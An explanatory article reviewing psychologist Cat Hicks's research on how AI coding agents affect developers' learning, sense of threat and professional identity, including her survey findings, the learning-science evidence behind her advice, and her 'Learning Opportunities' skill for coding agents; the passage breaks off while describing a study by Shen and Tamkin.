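# Cat Hicks on AI coding assistance, learning and developer identity

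## Who Cat Hicks is and the psychology she works from

Cat Hicks is a psychologist who studies how software developers learn and work together. Much of her recent work is about AI coding assistance, software that writes, explains or changes code on request. She argues that how these tools affect developers' skills and sense of themselves depends largely on how their teams treat learning and how each developer manages their own thinking. She draws on her own studies of working developers and on other psychologists' experiments, which were mostly with students.

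Hicks earned her doctorate in quantitative experimental psychology at the University of California San Diego, then studied how people learn technical skills, first at Google and later at Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons. From 2022 to 2025, according to the dates on her consultancy's website, she was vice-president of research at Pluralsight, a company that sells technical training. She founded the Developer Success Lab there, a small group that studied software teams and published its survey questions for anyone to reuse. She now runs Catharsis Consulting, which she started in 2019. She also writes the newsletter *Fight for the Human* and co-hosts *Change, Technically*, a podcast about science and inclusion in technology.

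Pluralsight sells training, and Catharsis sells research and advice on how teams learn, so both have had a commercial interest in the finding that learning is worthwhile. Hicks partly offsets this by working openly. She releases her measures for free, registered the hypotheses of her main AI study in advance, and has said publicly that the data did not support some of them.

CRC Press published her book, *The Psychology of Software Teams*, in July 2026. AI is not its main subject, and none of the seven chapter titles mentions it. Bellavance (2026), who interviewed Hicks for a podcast, reported in *Developers Are People* that she considered the book relevant to AI but not primarily about it. The connection is more prominent on the Catharsis website, which advertises "lasting capability in the AI era" to readers.

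Coding tools changed a great deal while Hicks was doing this work. In 2023 a typical coding assistant suggested the next line or few lines as the developer typed, and a chatbot in another window answered questions. By 2026 developers could hand a whole task to an agent, which searches the existing code, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. In this way of working, called agentic coding, the developer sets the task and checks the result. Developers who accept one line at a time still have to keep the plan in their heads, but those who delegate the task can end up responsible for code they have never worked through. Hicks thinks this makes learning a more pressing problem than it was.

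### Programming as social learning

Hicks starts from the claim that people write software largely by learning from one another. She explained it at length in a 2025 keynote at a conference held by Posit, which makes data-science software. She told the audience that humans are very good, flexible imitators who copy what works, adapt it and pass it on. Over time, a group's solutions become better than anything one member would have invented alone. Social scientists call this cumulative culture.

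Her best illustration comes from programming contests that the software company MathWorks ran over 14 years. Researchers analysed more than 21 million lines of code from 19 contests in which entrants could see and reuse each other's solutions. Successful code spread immediately. Some entrants made small tweaks to it, while others tried completely new approaches. Most new approaches failed, but a few brought large gains, and other entrants then copied and refined those. The contests are a favourable case, since everyone's code was visible and a score settled which version was better. On a company team, a developer may not know what a colleague tried last week, or may not want to admit needing to ask.

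With Ana Hevesi, an early community manager at the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, Hicks developed the idea into a paper, *A Cumulative Culture Theory for Developer Problem-Solving* (2024). They drew on cases from the history of technology communities, including what happens to newcomers when a site gives them no easy way to join in. Such cases make a theory plausible, but Hicks and Hevesi chose which ones to discuss, so the cases cannot establish how often solitary work succeeds. In *Updates from the Psychology of Software Teams!*, Hicks (2026) announced a free book-club guide that turns the theory into an exercise. Readers pick a piece of code they are proud of and trace how much of it came from documentation, a colleague's earlier work or an open-source library.

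Hicks contrasts this picture with what she calls the "brains in jars" model, in which developers are isolated minds whose feelings and relationships have nothing to do with technical problem solving. She looks for three symptoms in organisations: people make a show of relentless effort, hitting their targets while burning out; they feel obliged to be emotionally cold; or they credit all real progress to a gifted few.

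The label "brains in jars" covers ideas that are hard to reconcile. Heavybit's *Brains in Jars with Dr. Cat Hicks* defines the model as a belief that engineers are interchangeable units of pure cognition, but the lone genius, which the label also covers, is by definition irreplaceable. Both ideas assume that ability resides in the individual, whatever the surroundings. Hicks treats the model as a loose set of stereotypes that some situations bring out. In ADI Pod's *The Psychology of Software Teams with Dr. Cat Hicks* (2026), the hosts report her view that nobody believes developers are not human. So "brains in jars" is best read as a memorable name, and the testable claims are in the narrower concepts it covers.

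According to the summary of Hicks's interview in Honeycomb's *AI/LLM in Software Teams*, AI sharpens the old disagreement, and fear about AI often reflects problems that teams already had, such as undervalued collaboration and unrealistic productivity targets.

### The main concepts, in one developer's week

Ruth, an invented developer, has just joined the team that maintains a shop's payment system. She asks a coding agent to fix a bug that charges some customers twice. The agent changes four files and the tests pass, but Ruth does not understand why the fix works.

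Whether Ruth tells anyone depends partly on the **psychological affordances** of her team, the messages and opportunities that show people what is possible for them there. Hicks explains the idea with a kayak, which let her travel along a coast she could never have swum. A team can similarly extend or limit what a person does. People learn whether it does one or the other by running small experiments, often without noticing. For example, Ruth posts a question in the team's chat. If a senior engineer answers with a sketch of how payments flow through the system, she learns that questions are a normal part of the job. If the answer is "it's all in the code", she will probably keep the next question to herself.

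By Tuesday Ruth has to decide how to spend the afternoon. A person with a **mastery goal** wants to learn or improve for its own sake, and with that goal Ruth would trace the payment code until she could explain the fix. A person with a **performance goal** wants to demonstrate competence, and with that goal she would ship the fix and start on something she can show at Thursday's demonstration. Most people have both goals. Hicks worries about people who care so much about looking competent that they avoid any situation where they might make a mistake. She describes an engineer who decided after a promotion that he could never again make a mistake in front of his team. In what Hicks calls the performance paradox, people in that position skip optional meetings and stop mentoring, and so give up activities that would have improved their skills.

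The wider research is less critical of performance goals than a quick reading of Hicks might suggest. Andrew Elliot and other psychologists who study achievement distinguish the wish to do better than others, which is often associated with good grades, from the fear of looking incompetent, which tends to be associated with poor ones. Hicks's warning fits this fear much better than it fits the wish to outperform others.

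Ruth's manager says that great programmers are born, not made. That is a **brilliance belief**, the belief that success in a field requires an innate, fixed gift. In *Building For The New Developer*, Hicks (2024) takes the concept from Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues, who surveyed academics in 30 disciplines for a 2015 paper in *Science*. The more the members of a discipline thought that success required brilliance, the smaller the share of women among its new PhDs. This correlation across disciplines does not establish that the belief drives women away, but it does suggest that communities, as well as individuals, can hold ideas about talent.

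The next day, an amused colleague interrupts Ruth's demonstration to ask whether she really doesn't know the keyboard shortcut. If this happens all the time, she works in a **contest culture**, where people must keep proving their technical worth against one another. Hicks thinks the two beliefs reinforce each other, since if only a few people can be brilliant, everyone has a reason to keep showing they are one of them. She measured both in her survey of AI skill threat, her name for developers' fear, anxiety and worry that AI-assisted coding will quickly make their skills obsolete.

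Ruth may still have a **growth mindset**, the belief that people can develop their ability through effort, good strategies and help. The psychologist Carol Dweck made the concept famous. It is nearly the opposite of a brilliance belief, but Ruth could hold both, because a growth mindset is about whether people can improve and a brilliance belief is about what a field demands. She could be confident on Friday that she will eventually understand the payment system and still suspect that her profession rewards only geniuses.

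### What Hicks found when she studied developers

For her first study of software teams, which she paid for herself, she interviewed 25 full-time developers. She also asked them to say aloud what they were deciding and why as they worked, a method psychologists call think-aloud. She sat across the table, where she could not see their code. She focused on fixing bugs and getting to know an unfamiliar codebase, two situations in which developers have to learn.

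The developers described a tension that Hicks named learning debt, by analogy with technical debt, the future work created by shortcuts in code. They knew that their work required them to learn, but they also picked up signs that they should not be seen doing it. A senior engineer reviewing their code might have no interest in the attempts that failed, or a manager might refuse to move a deadline and tell them to learn in the evenings and at weekends. They kept learning but hid it, so their colleagues didn't benefit from what they had found out, and the next person had to start from nothing.

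A study like this is good for uncovering a process that a questionnaire would miss, because the researcher does not have to know in advance what to ask. But interviews with twenty-five people can't show how common the process is across the industry. Hicks also did not follow teams over time, so the study can't show whether the problem grows, as the word "debt" implies. On the Catharsis website, Hicks writes that environments which discourage learning "compound into collective capability loss". That is a reasonable hypothesis to draw from the interviews, but they did not measure any such loss.

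Leaders may have trouble noticing the problem. When Hicks asked 465 engineering managers whether their organisations saw and valued technical effort, as distinct from results, 88% said yes. She told the Posit audience that about 24% of the developers who reported to them agreed. The gap means that a manager's impression is a poor guide to how a team feels, though it does not prove that the developers were right.

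The developer thriving study was a much larger attempt to measure good environments. Hicks and Lee (2024), in *Developer Thriving*, surveyed 1,282 full-time developers in more than 12 industries. They asked about four factors:

- learning culture, meaning a team environment in which learning is visible, shared and treated as part of competent work;
- agency, the sense that one's actions have results and that one has a say;
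- belonging, the belief that one is accepted and that people like oneself fit in;
- self-efficacy, the confidence that one can deal with an unexpected problem, together with motivation.

The questions were fairly concrete. In Pluralsight's *How to thrive in tech*, Hicks gives the example of asking developers how likely they would be to speak up if they thought someone was measuring their team wrongly. Developers who scored higher on the four factors also rated themselves more productive.

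The sample was large and varied, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one company, but the direction of the effect is unclear. A supportive team may make people productive, but people whose work is going well may also feel more capable and more at home, and some managers may be kinder to those who get more done. The same developers supplied both sets of ratings, so a cheerful respondent would tend to score high on everything. Their ratings of their own productivity also don't measure output directly. Hicks and Lee call their factors "predictive" in the statistical sense, meaning that knowing one score helps to guess the other. In her keynote, Hicks called thriving "a pretty good signal" of a place where people can be productive, which is about right. To show that a better environment causes better work, researchers would have to change the environment on some teams and compare them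 with others.

### How strong the borrowed psychology is

Psychologists have run experiments of that kind on growth mindset and belonging, though with students. Typically, one group spends less than an hour on a reading and writing exercise, a control group does a similar exercise on another topic, and the researchers compare the two groups' grades months later.

Growth-mindset exercises have small average effects. In a 2018 meta-analysis in *Psychological Science*, Victoria Sisk and colleagues found an average gain in academic achievement of 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 53rd percentile. Brooke Macnamara and Alexander Burgoyne (2023), in *Do Growth Mindset Interventions Impact Students' Academic Achievement?*, found a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero once they corrected for journals' tendency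 to publish positive results. Jeni Burnette and colleagues reviewed much of the same literature that year and were more favourable, arguing that the benefits are larger than average for the students the exercises are meant to help.

The largest single trials give that argument some support. In *A National Experiment Reveals Where a Growth Mindset Improves Achievement*, David Yeager and colleagues (2019) tested a short online exercise on about 12,000 American ninth-graders. It raised lower-achieving students' grades by 0.10 points on a four-point scale, with larger gains in schools where other students were willing to take on hard problems. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Gregory Walton and colleagues tested a belonging exercise on 26,911 students at 22 colleges. Students were taught that worries about fitting in are common at first and usually fade. The exercise increased the share of students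 who completed their first year full-time, but only at colleges that gave students from their group real opportunities to belong.

Walton and Yeager had already proposed an explanation in *Seed and Soil* (2020). They compared a helpful belief to a seed and argued that it grows only in a setting that lets people act on it. Anyone can blame the setting after an intervention fails, but the explanation is credible in the ninth-grade trial because Yeager and colleagues planned the comparison beforehand and measured the schools' norms separately, using the choices of students in the control group.

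Hicks applies the metaphor to software teams. She tells individual developers to look after the seed, for instance by giving more room to mastery goals, and tells leaders that their job is to look after the soil. The trials partly support her, since they give little reason to expect much from a mindset workshop on a team that punishes questions. They don't show how much a developer would gain from a better team environment, because the researchers compared existing schools and colleges without trying to improve them. A lesson on growth mindset would probably do little for Ruth while her colleagues laugh at what she doesn't know, but the trials did not test whether a working adult like her would become a better engineer if they stopped.

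## AI skill threat and developers' professional identity

When AI coding assistance arrived, Hicks had a chance to see how developers in different team environments react to the same change. In her 2025 Posit keynote, she said she had been reluctant to study AI because the subject felt so loaded, but that technical people talked about it like people under threat. She uses "threat" to mean a state in which people expect to lose something important, such as control or fair treatment, and prioritize protecting themselves. Almost anyone would enter that state when facing an oncoming car, and Hicks thinks people who deeply value technical work can enter it when they believe someone is about to take that work away.

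### What developers fear

In a 2024 talk, *Why the psychological science of software teams unlocks the future*, Hicks breaks AI skill threat into three fears: that others won't judge a developer fairly, that the developer won't change skills fast enough, and that the work will lose what the developer loves about it.

In *What helps an identity crisis?*, Hicks (2026) quotes her own book as saying that developers worry about how their skills will change and about whether leaders and communities will be accurate and fair in what they expect from AI. Suppose the manager of Ruth, the invented developer on the payments team, watches an agent fix a bug in ten minutes and starts to expect every fix to take that long. Her reputation as a competent engineer now depends on someone who misunderstands the tool, and when the next fix takes two days, he may conclude that she is slow.

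Ruth may also have spent years learning to trace faults by hand, and being good at it is part of how she knows she is a real engineer. If agents take over that task, she has to become a beginner again in front of colleagues who laugh at beginners. Or she might learn to direct agents, keep her job and get a pay rise, but miss spending hours on a puzzle. Pluralsight's *Generative-AI Adoption Toolkit* describes obsolete skills as a threat to developers' "identities as software practitioners".

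Hicks connects these fears to research on social identity threat, a state of vigilance in which people anticipate that others may devalue them because of a group they belong to. She cites a questionnaire that Kroeper and colleagues developed in nine studies with 8,533 participants. Psychologists have mostly studied the state in relation to identities such as race and gender, and Hicks extends it to professions. But developers are generally well paid and well regarded, so findings about groups that others already look down on may not fully apply to them. Schmitt, Gajos and Mokryn (2024), in *Generative AI in the software engineering domain*, also used occupational identity to study how software engineers make sense of generative AI.

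### The New Developer survey

For *The New Developer* (2023, later revised), Hicks, Lee and Foster-Marks surveyed developers in more than 12 industries who were starting to use generative AI at work. Hicks wanted people from real teams and posted in many forums to reach groups that other surveys miss. More than 30% of the participants were women, compared with the 3% or 4% she had noticed in large developer surveys. This makes comparisons between groups far more informative, but the sample was still not random. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to answer, so the percentages describe the participants better than they describe the profession.

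The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance and committed to publishing whatever they found. This makes it harder to run dozens of comparisons and present a chance result as a prediction. Nobody had a scale for AI skill threat, so they wrote new questions, building on scales that other psychologists had tested.

Between 43% and 45% of participants showed the threat, depending on the question. Computer Weekly's *Fixing developer AI fear is a team effort* gives the wording of two survey items:

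- 45% felt some degree of anxiety or unease about "how generative AI will change software development";
- 43% were at least somewhat worried that many of the skills they currently used would "become obsolete very quickly".

Both figures include mild unease as well as dread. The anxiety item is also broad, since a developer who expected AI to fill the codebase with bugs could agree with it without doubting her own skills. Neither item covers unfair judgment or the loss of work one loves, so the headline figure does not cover all three of Hicks's fears. Pluralsight's *AI Toolkit Assessment* acknowledges that no single measure can capture all of AI skill threat. Computer Weekly reported that a majority of developers had it, but the figures in its article contradict this.

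Hicks has given several sizes for the sample. The best figure to use is 3,267, which she gives on the Catharsis website and which fits the paper's abstract (more than 3,000 engineers and developers). Her 2024 slides list more than 2,400 professional developers. That figure may leave out the engineering managers she included in a total of over 3,000 in RedMonk's *Psychology, Technological Innovation, and Why We Need Science* (2025). In her keynote, she spoke of more than 5,000 developers and managers. She may have been combining several projects, since the 3,267, the 1,282 participants in her developer thriving study and the 465 managers she surveyed separately add up to 5,014. If so, the keynote figure does not apply to the results on AI skill threat.

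The slides also give figures of 63% for contest culture and 32% for "thriving culture", meaning learning culture together with belonging. These are almost certainly the shares of developers in each culture who showed AI skill threat, because 63 is about twice 32 and Hicks told the Posit audience that developers in "lone genius" cultures were twice as likely to have it. In a post that Grimm (2026), a programmer, reproduced on his blog, she wrote that developers' identity threat was "cut in half" in learning and belonging cultures.

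The 32% rate is about half that of developers in contest cultures, but only about a quarter lower than the 43% for the whole sample. In the keynote, Hicks asked her listeners to imagine a drug that halved their rates. A drug trial compares patients with similar people who did not take the drug, whereas she compared two contrasting groups who may differ in many other ways.

### From a team's culture to a developer's fear

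Hicks and her colleagues also tried to explain the gap with mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of the link between two variables operates through a third. In one model, developers who hold brilliance beliefs and work in a contest culture have stronger imposter feelings, or doubts about whether their skill and accomplishments are real. Developers with stronger imposter feelings report more AI skill threat. Ruth, for example, hears that great programmers are born and has to prove herself at every demonstration. She starts to suspect that she was never any good, and an agent that can do part of her job seems to confirm her suspicion.

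A simplified version, with contest culture alone as the starting point, needs two equations:

- imposter feelings = *a* × contest culture + error
- AI skill threat = *b* × imposter feelings + *c* × contest culture + error

The indirect effect, the part that runs through imposter feelings, is *a* × *b*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point of contest culture goes with 0.5 points more imposter feeling and that, among developers in equally competitive cultures, each extra point of imposter feeling goes with 0.4 points more threat. The indirect effect is then 0.2. If *c* is 0.1, the total effect is 0.3, and two-thirds of it runs through imposter feelings.

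The other model starts from learning culture and belonging. Developers who had more of both reported less AI skill threat and rated themselves more productive, and those who rated themselves more productive also rated their teams more effective. Hicks asks about individual productivity and team effectiveness separately because a developer can be productive on an ineffective team.

The arrows in both models come from the researchers' theory. Participants answered all the questions at one time, and the same correlations would fit the reverse order equally well. A developer who fears AI might begin to doubt her ability and then see conversations at work as contests. Newly announced redundancies could also cause the competition, the self-doubt and the fear all at once. Registering the analysis in advance fixes which model the researchers will test but does not rule out the others. Researchers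 could learn more about the order by measuring a team's culture first and its developers' fear some months later, but they would need an experiment to establish cause, as with the developer thriving study.

Hicks is not consistent about this limit. She told RedMonk that the study was observational, but she writes in her slides that thriving cultures "drive" better outcomes. On the Catharsis website she writes that improving learning culture alone, "changing nothing else", goes with gains of 25–30% in team effectiveness. In a survey analysis, that phrase can only mean holding other answers constant statistically. The website also describes the research as a study of agentic coding, but Pluralsight released the results in 2023, when a typical assistant suggested a few lines at a time. Some figures in Hicks's 2025 announcement match those from 2023, which suggests that the data are the same.

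### Differences between groups

Racially minoritized developers, those whom their society treats as a racial minority, reported more AI skill threat than others, nearly double according to Hicks's slides. According to Pluralsight's *The New Developer Research Paper*, 56% of them had a negative view of the quality of AI's coding output, compared with 28% of all developers.

Of all participants, 74% planned to learn more about AI-assisted coding. Racially minoritized developers were more likely than others to plan this. Women and LGBTQ+ developers were less likely to and, according to the slides, were more often left out when their teams adopted AI. In the 2025 announcement, Hicks suggests that these developers may lack resources. Tanglao (2025), who reposted the announcement in *AI stuff to code effectively requires time and $*, thinks the missing resources are time and money. That is plausible,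 but some developers might have no plan to learn more because they already know the tools or think they are bad.

Hicks wants companies that are keen on AI to learn from the 56% rather than just try to win them over, because these developers may have noticed risks that enthusiasts missed. In 2023 there was good reason to take a low opinion of the tools seriously. LeadDev's *Researchers say generative AI isn't replacing devs any time soon* (2024) covered work at Princeton and the University of Chicago which suggested that language models were a long way from solving common software engineering problems. Coding agents have improved so much since then that the 56% figure doesn't show how good their output is today, but it is still a reason to ask sceptical developers what they see when they check that output.

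The results for racially minoritized developers are hard to reconcile with the model built on imposter feelings. According to Hicks's slides, this group also had high coding self-efficacy, or confidence in their ability to code. If AI skill threat came mainly from self-doubt, a confident group should report less of it, but this group reported more. Perhaps these developers expect others to judge them unfairly however good they are. Hicks told RedMonk that the technology industry had borrowed the idea of psychological safety from psychology but not that of organisational fairness. She has since written about fairness in *Organizational Fairness is a precondition for good problem-solving cultures* (Hicks, 2026).

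### Programming as a craft

Some of the strongest feeling about AI comes from developers who regard programming as a craft. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, recommended Jeremy Scheff's *My obituary for programming* for capturing what people who enjoyed the puzzle of writing code have lost. Scheff remembers companies paying people to solve tricky little logic puzzles however they liked. Scheff adds that the puzzles paid well because "regular people" couldn't do them, so status was part of the pleasure.

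Hicks accepts that the loss is real. In her interview with Honeycomb, she called something in what people write about programming as a craft "very true and beautiful", though she also suspected that some of them use the argument because they hope it will work. She asked the hosts to think about people who would otherwise never touch code but could earn much more by using a little of it. They are never going to care about the craft, and Hicks finds it "a little unkind" to insist that everyone work at an expert's depth.

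Hicks is right that the experts' loss doesn't settle who should get to program. An accountant who automates a monthly report takes nothing away from Ruth. But Hicks's reply doesn't help a developer whose employer tells her to stop writing code by hand. That developer objects to losing control over her own work, not to other people programming. Hicks's framework can include this complaint, because agency is one of her four factors in developer thriving, but her argument here doesn't address it. In a 2026 piece on the developer identity crisis, LeadDev warned that companies risk alienating talented people with rigid rules about using AI.

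DX's *The AI-native developer* summarises a survey of more than 1,300 developers and interviews with 22 fluent users of AI. Developers tied their identity closely to coding, debugging and design, yet they were open to more help from AI with those tasks. They saw a much smaller role for it in talking to customers and colleagues. Many seem to want to keep responsibility for the code without having to type all of it. These findings complicate a division proposed by one of Hicks's interviewers, in which people who see code as creative tend to oppose AI and people who care mainly about the product tend to favour it.

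### Whether the fear is realistic

Developers may be afraid simply because AI really is making their skills obsolete, in which case a kinder team would ease their fear but not keep their skills from becoming obsolete. An essay in Fortune (2026) makes a similar argument about "competence vertigo", which is mastering a skill only to find that it is already out of date. The essay distinguishes this from imposter syndrome, in which a person misreads a stable environment. If this is right, some of what Hicks treats as self-doubt in her model may have been accurate observation.

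Dash (2026), a technology writer, expects managers to hand coding to AI systems directed by lower-paid product staff, or to direct the systems themselves. Dash also points out that coders are generally happy to learn new skills, so resistance to learning doesn't explain their distress well. Newport, in *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, argues that managing agents takes much less skill than writing good code from scratch, so the shift could lead to fewer and worse-paid jobs.

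Recent research on identity is more mixed. The most fluent developers in the DX study, who ran several agents at once, expected AI to write 90–100% of code within two years, and the prospect energised them. Expecting that much automation is therefore not enough to make a developer afraid. However, these developers had already found a good role working with AI, and one interviewee described the choice as embracing AI or getting out of the career. GitHub's *The new identity of a developer* similarly reports that advanced users see themselves as creative directors of code. But GitHub sells a coding assistant, and people who have done well with such tools are the least likely to feel threatened by them.

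Even satisfied users worry, often about losing skills rather than about those skills becoming obsolete. *Developer Productivity in the Age of Generative AI* reports on 2025 interviews with 12 senior engineers, who described moving from "coder to conductor" and having more autonomy, but were anxious about losing their skills. Some of DX's interviewees wondered whether they were improving as engineers or only at writing prompts, and whether juniors who delegate from their first day would ever learn the basics. Shen and Tamkin (2026) take up the same problem in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asking how AI assistance affects the skills people need to supervise AI. Because these developers fear losing skills they will still need, Hicks's survey item about obsolescence would not necessarily capture their worry.

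Hicks's strongest reply is the gap between 63% and 32%. Developers in both kinds of culture faced the same technology, so a general forecast about AI cannot explain why one group was so much more afraid. But companies with contest cultures may also be quicker to replace people, in which case their developers would have more reason to be afraid. Hicks came close to this point when she told Honeycomb that developers are afraid they won't share in the gains from AI, and that some leaders may use it "to tell a good story about their layoff". A one-time survey cannot show whether a culture only makes developers anxious or also puts their livelihoods at risk. To find out, researchers would have to follow developers for years and check whether the most worried were also the most likely to lose pay or work.

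The developers who feared in 2023 that their current skills would soon be obsolete were partly right. By 2026, agents were doing much of the hands-on coding that had been a source of professional pride, though developers still have to decide what to build and check whether it works. Their forecast was more accurate than the reassurance in LeadDev's 2024 headline.

None of this refutes the idea of AI skill threat, because a threat can be real, but it does affect how a company should respond. Pluralsight sells training, so it benefits if developers fear for their skills and employers believe learning is the answer. Training could help Ruth if her skills are out of date, but it would help her much less if her employer has decided it needs fewer engineers.

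## How developers can keep learning while AI writes the code

Retraining can help Ruth only if she can learn while an agent does most of the typing, and many developers doubt that they can. Juavinett and Hicks discuss this worry at length in *You can learn with AI*, an episode of their podcast. Hicks doesn't expect anyone's mind to "melt" from using AI, and she thinks the tools could become very effective for learning. But she worries that by default they make everything feel fluent and complete, when people sometimes learn more by taking incomplete steps.

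Hicks also warns that juniors who never learn to debug will go on to become mid-level engineers. This is compatible with her optimism about what people can do with the tools, because the warning is about what happens if they accept whatever the tools produce. A junior can learn a lot from an agent by working out why each fix works, but one who simply accepts the fixes might go five years without ever finding a fault alone.

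Hicks gave her advice in two essays, both called "Cognitive Helmets for the AI Bicycle", published in October 2025 and March 2026. On the front page of Fight for the Human, she introduces the first by saying that developers tell her they fear losing their problem-solving skills, opportunities to learn and critical thinking. She recommends better metacognition, which means monitoring and directing one's own thinking and learning. In a passage that Stephens (2026) reposted in *Cognitive Helmets for the AI Bicycle*, she writes that metacognitive strategies are associated with a "not-trivial" share of the differences in people's performance, separately from their intellectual ability and educational resources. This association is encouraging, but it may partly reflect good students having more attention to spare for how they study.

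### Why fluent code misleads

People tend to judge how well they have learned something by how easy it feels. *Creating Desirable Difficulties to Enhance Learning* gives the example of readers who reread a chapter and mistake their familiarity with the text for comprehension. Hicks thinks clean, generated code has the same effect. Ruth can read all of the agent's fix without stumbling and still not know what would break if she removed a line.

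The illusion is hard to correct. In a 2008 experiment, Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork taught people to recognise painters' styles. They showed each of some painters' works in a block and mixed the other painters' works together. Most participants learned more from the mixed paintings, yet most said afterwards that the blocks had worked at least as well. Bjork and Bjork (2023), in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*, warn that such beliefs lead learners and teachers to manage learning badly.

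Hicks also sees some people make the opposite mistake of concluding that learning has to feel awful. They stay up all night because that is the only kind of hard work they trust. She recommends specific kinds of effort, most of which psychologists have tested for decades.

### Guessing, recalling and coming back later

The first is to guess before looking, which psychologists call pretesting. Lindsey Richland, Nate Kornell and Liche Kao tested it in 2009 by asking students questions about an essay they had not yet read. The students got most of the answers wrong, but later remembered that material better than students who had spent the extra time studying. Hicks suggests that a failed guess directs attention to gaps in what a person knows.

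Pretesting is closely related to the generation effect, in which people remember what they produce better than what they only read. Brown, Roediger and McDaniel (2014) cite an early experiment by Larry Jacoby, in which people either read a pair of words such as "foot" and "shoe" or worked out the second word from some of its letters. They were better at remembering the words they had worked out. The benefit shrank if they had seen the answer moments before, since they could then repeat it without solving anything. A developer who copies out an agent's solution by hand can similarly reproduce it without solving the problem.

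Retrieval practice means recalling something from memory instead of looking at it again. Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read short passages, then either reread them or write down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the rereaders recalled more, 81% against 75%, but a week later the students who had tested themselves recalled more, 56% against 42%.

Hicks also worries that agents push people into "massive cramming sessions", because there is always another finished piece of work to accept. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and found that 38 repetitions spread over three days worked as well for him as 68 on a single day. This spacing effect is among the most reliable results in memory research, particularly when people need to remember something for more than a month.

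Karpicke and O'Day (2024) describe Roediger's argument that all memory effects have exceptions, including retrieval practice and spacing. Most of the classic experiments tested memory for words or short texts. Understanding a payment system requires remembering a great deal, but also reasoning about how the parts interact. The experiments therefore justify trying these methods on code, but we can't tell from them how much the methods will help.

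### Checking unfamiliar code against a familiar language

The second essay is subtitled "The Sometimes-Wrong Bot", and Hicks has a method for working with one. She taught herself R, a statistics language, but has struggled to learn Python. When an AI system writes Python for her, she checks it against what she knows from R.

Suppose she asks for the standard deviation of 2, 4 and 6. R's usual function returns 2, while the default in NumPy, a popular Python library, returns about 1.63. Both start from the same sum of squared differences from the mean, which is 8:

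- R divides by one less than the number of values: √(8/2) = 2
- NumPy divides by the number of values: √(8/3) ≈ 1.63

Neither is a bug, but someone who knows R would notice the mismatch, find the cause and learn something about Python that she might otherwise have missed for years.

Hicks explains the method in terms of schemas, the general patterns experts use to organise what they know. In 1981, Michelene Chi and colleagues asked people to sort physics problems. Beginners grouped them by visible features such as pulleys and slopes, while experts grouped them by the principle needed to solve them. A developer who has a schema for a task can recognise that task in a new language. But junior developers, the people Hicks is most worried about, may not know any language well enough to use as the reference, so they are the least able to use this method.

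### The Learning Opportunities skill

Early in 2026 Hicks turned these ideas into *Learning Opportunities*, a free "skill", which is a file of instructions that a coding agent loads when it is relevant. She calls it a "dynamic textbook" that draws its examples from the developer's own project. It works with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

*Skillshub learning-opportunities* reproduces the instructions. Hicks tells the agent to offer an exercise of 10 to 15 minutes after any of these events:

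- it has created new files or modules;
- it has changed the structure of a database;
- it has reorganised code or made a decision about the system's design;
- it has used a pattern that is unfamiliar to the developer;
- the developer has asked "why" during the work.

The agent offers an exercise in one short sentence, and the developer can refuse. Once the developer refuses an offer or completes two exercises, the agent should make no more offers in that session. *Agent-skills learning-opportunities*, a version distributed by another group, also rules out offers during urgent debugging and quick fixes, or when the developer says "just ship it".

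Suppose one of the four files in Ruth's fix for double charging changes the database schema, which defines what each table can hold. The agent added a request number column to the payments table and a rule that no two rows can have the same number. The code now saves each payment's row before it contacts the card company. Once the tests pass, the agent asks whether Ruth would like a quick exercise on the new rule, and she says yes.

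It then asks her to predict what will happen if a customer's browser sends the same payment request twice, a tenth of a second apart. Hicks requires the message to end there, with no hints, sample answers or further questions, because the agent would otherwise tend to answer its own question. She also had to suppress the replies that the software suggests to users.

Ruth predicts that the code will check the table, find the first payment and ignore the second request. The agent should tell her plainly that this is wrong, then work through why with her. Both requests might check the table before either has saved anything, so both would find it empty and try to save a row. The database would accept one row and reject the other, and the rejected request would never reach the card company. Ruth can now explain why the rule has to be in the database and why a check in the code would not be enough.

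If she had predicted the rejection without giving a reason, the agent should have acknowledged the prediction without assuming she understood the cause. It might next ask her to find the rule in the file herself, giving less guidance as she gets to know the project. At the start of her next session, it could ask what she remembers about duplicate payments, which adds retrieval and spacing.

The timing is a weakness because pretesting and generation both require an attempt before the answer appears, and here the agent has already finished the work. Hicks partly addresses this with an exercise in which developers sketch their own approach before looking at the agent's. Other designs require the effort earlier. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), Claude Code has its own Learning style, which leaves small, strategic pieces of the code for the developer to write. *Exploring the Design Space of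 Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) describes a tool that hides the generated code and reveals each line only after the learner has answered a question about it.

### How far anyone has tested the skill

Hicks interviewed developers about what frustrated or worried them in agentic coding and used their answers in designing the skill. She tried its exercises for a couple of days on one of her own finished research projects, approaching the project as a novice would. Juavinett used the skill while analysing data for a paper. It led her to justify her choice of statistical correction, which she thought a reviewer might also have asked about. When she said that the tool "made" her do things, Hicks objected that Juavinett had been in charge and had chosen to slow down.

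Making the exercise optional limits what the skill can do. It suits a developer who already has a mastery goal and whose manager doesn't mind losing fifteen minutes. On a team with a lot of learning debt, Ruth might refuse every offer for fear of being seen studying.

SkillsCat, a directory of such files, lists about 2,100 GitHub stars for Hicks's skill. Stars indicate interest, but Hicks has not published data on whether users learn more. One programmer reasonably complained in an online discussion that the skill came with no benchmarks or evaluations, and asked how anyone could know it was better than an automatically generated one. Hicks suggests that users add checks of whether the agent follows the instructions. These would at least catch an agent that gives away the answer, but they would not show whether Ruth could fix the next payment bug alone.

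She also supplies survey questions for teams to answer before and after trying the skill. The questions come from her research on developer thriving and AI skill threat, so they can show whether people feel better about learning. Testing developers' abilities would require having them do something without the agent.

### What Shen and Tamkin found

Shen and Tamkin ran such a test in a study for Anthropic, which had little commercial reason to want the result they got. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. The researchers randomly gave half the programmers a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, mostly on debugging, reading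 code and Trio's concepts.

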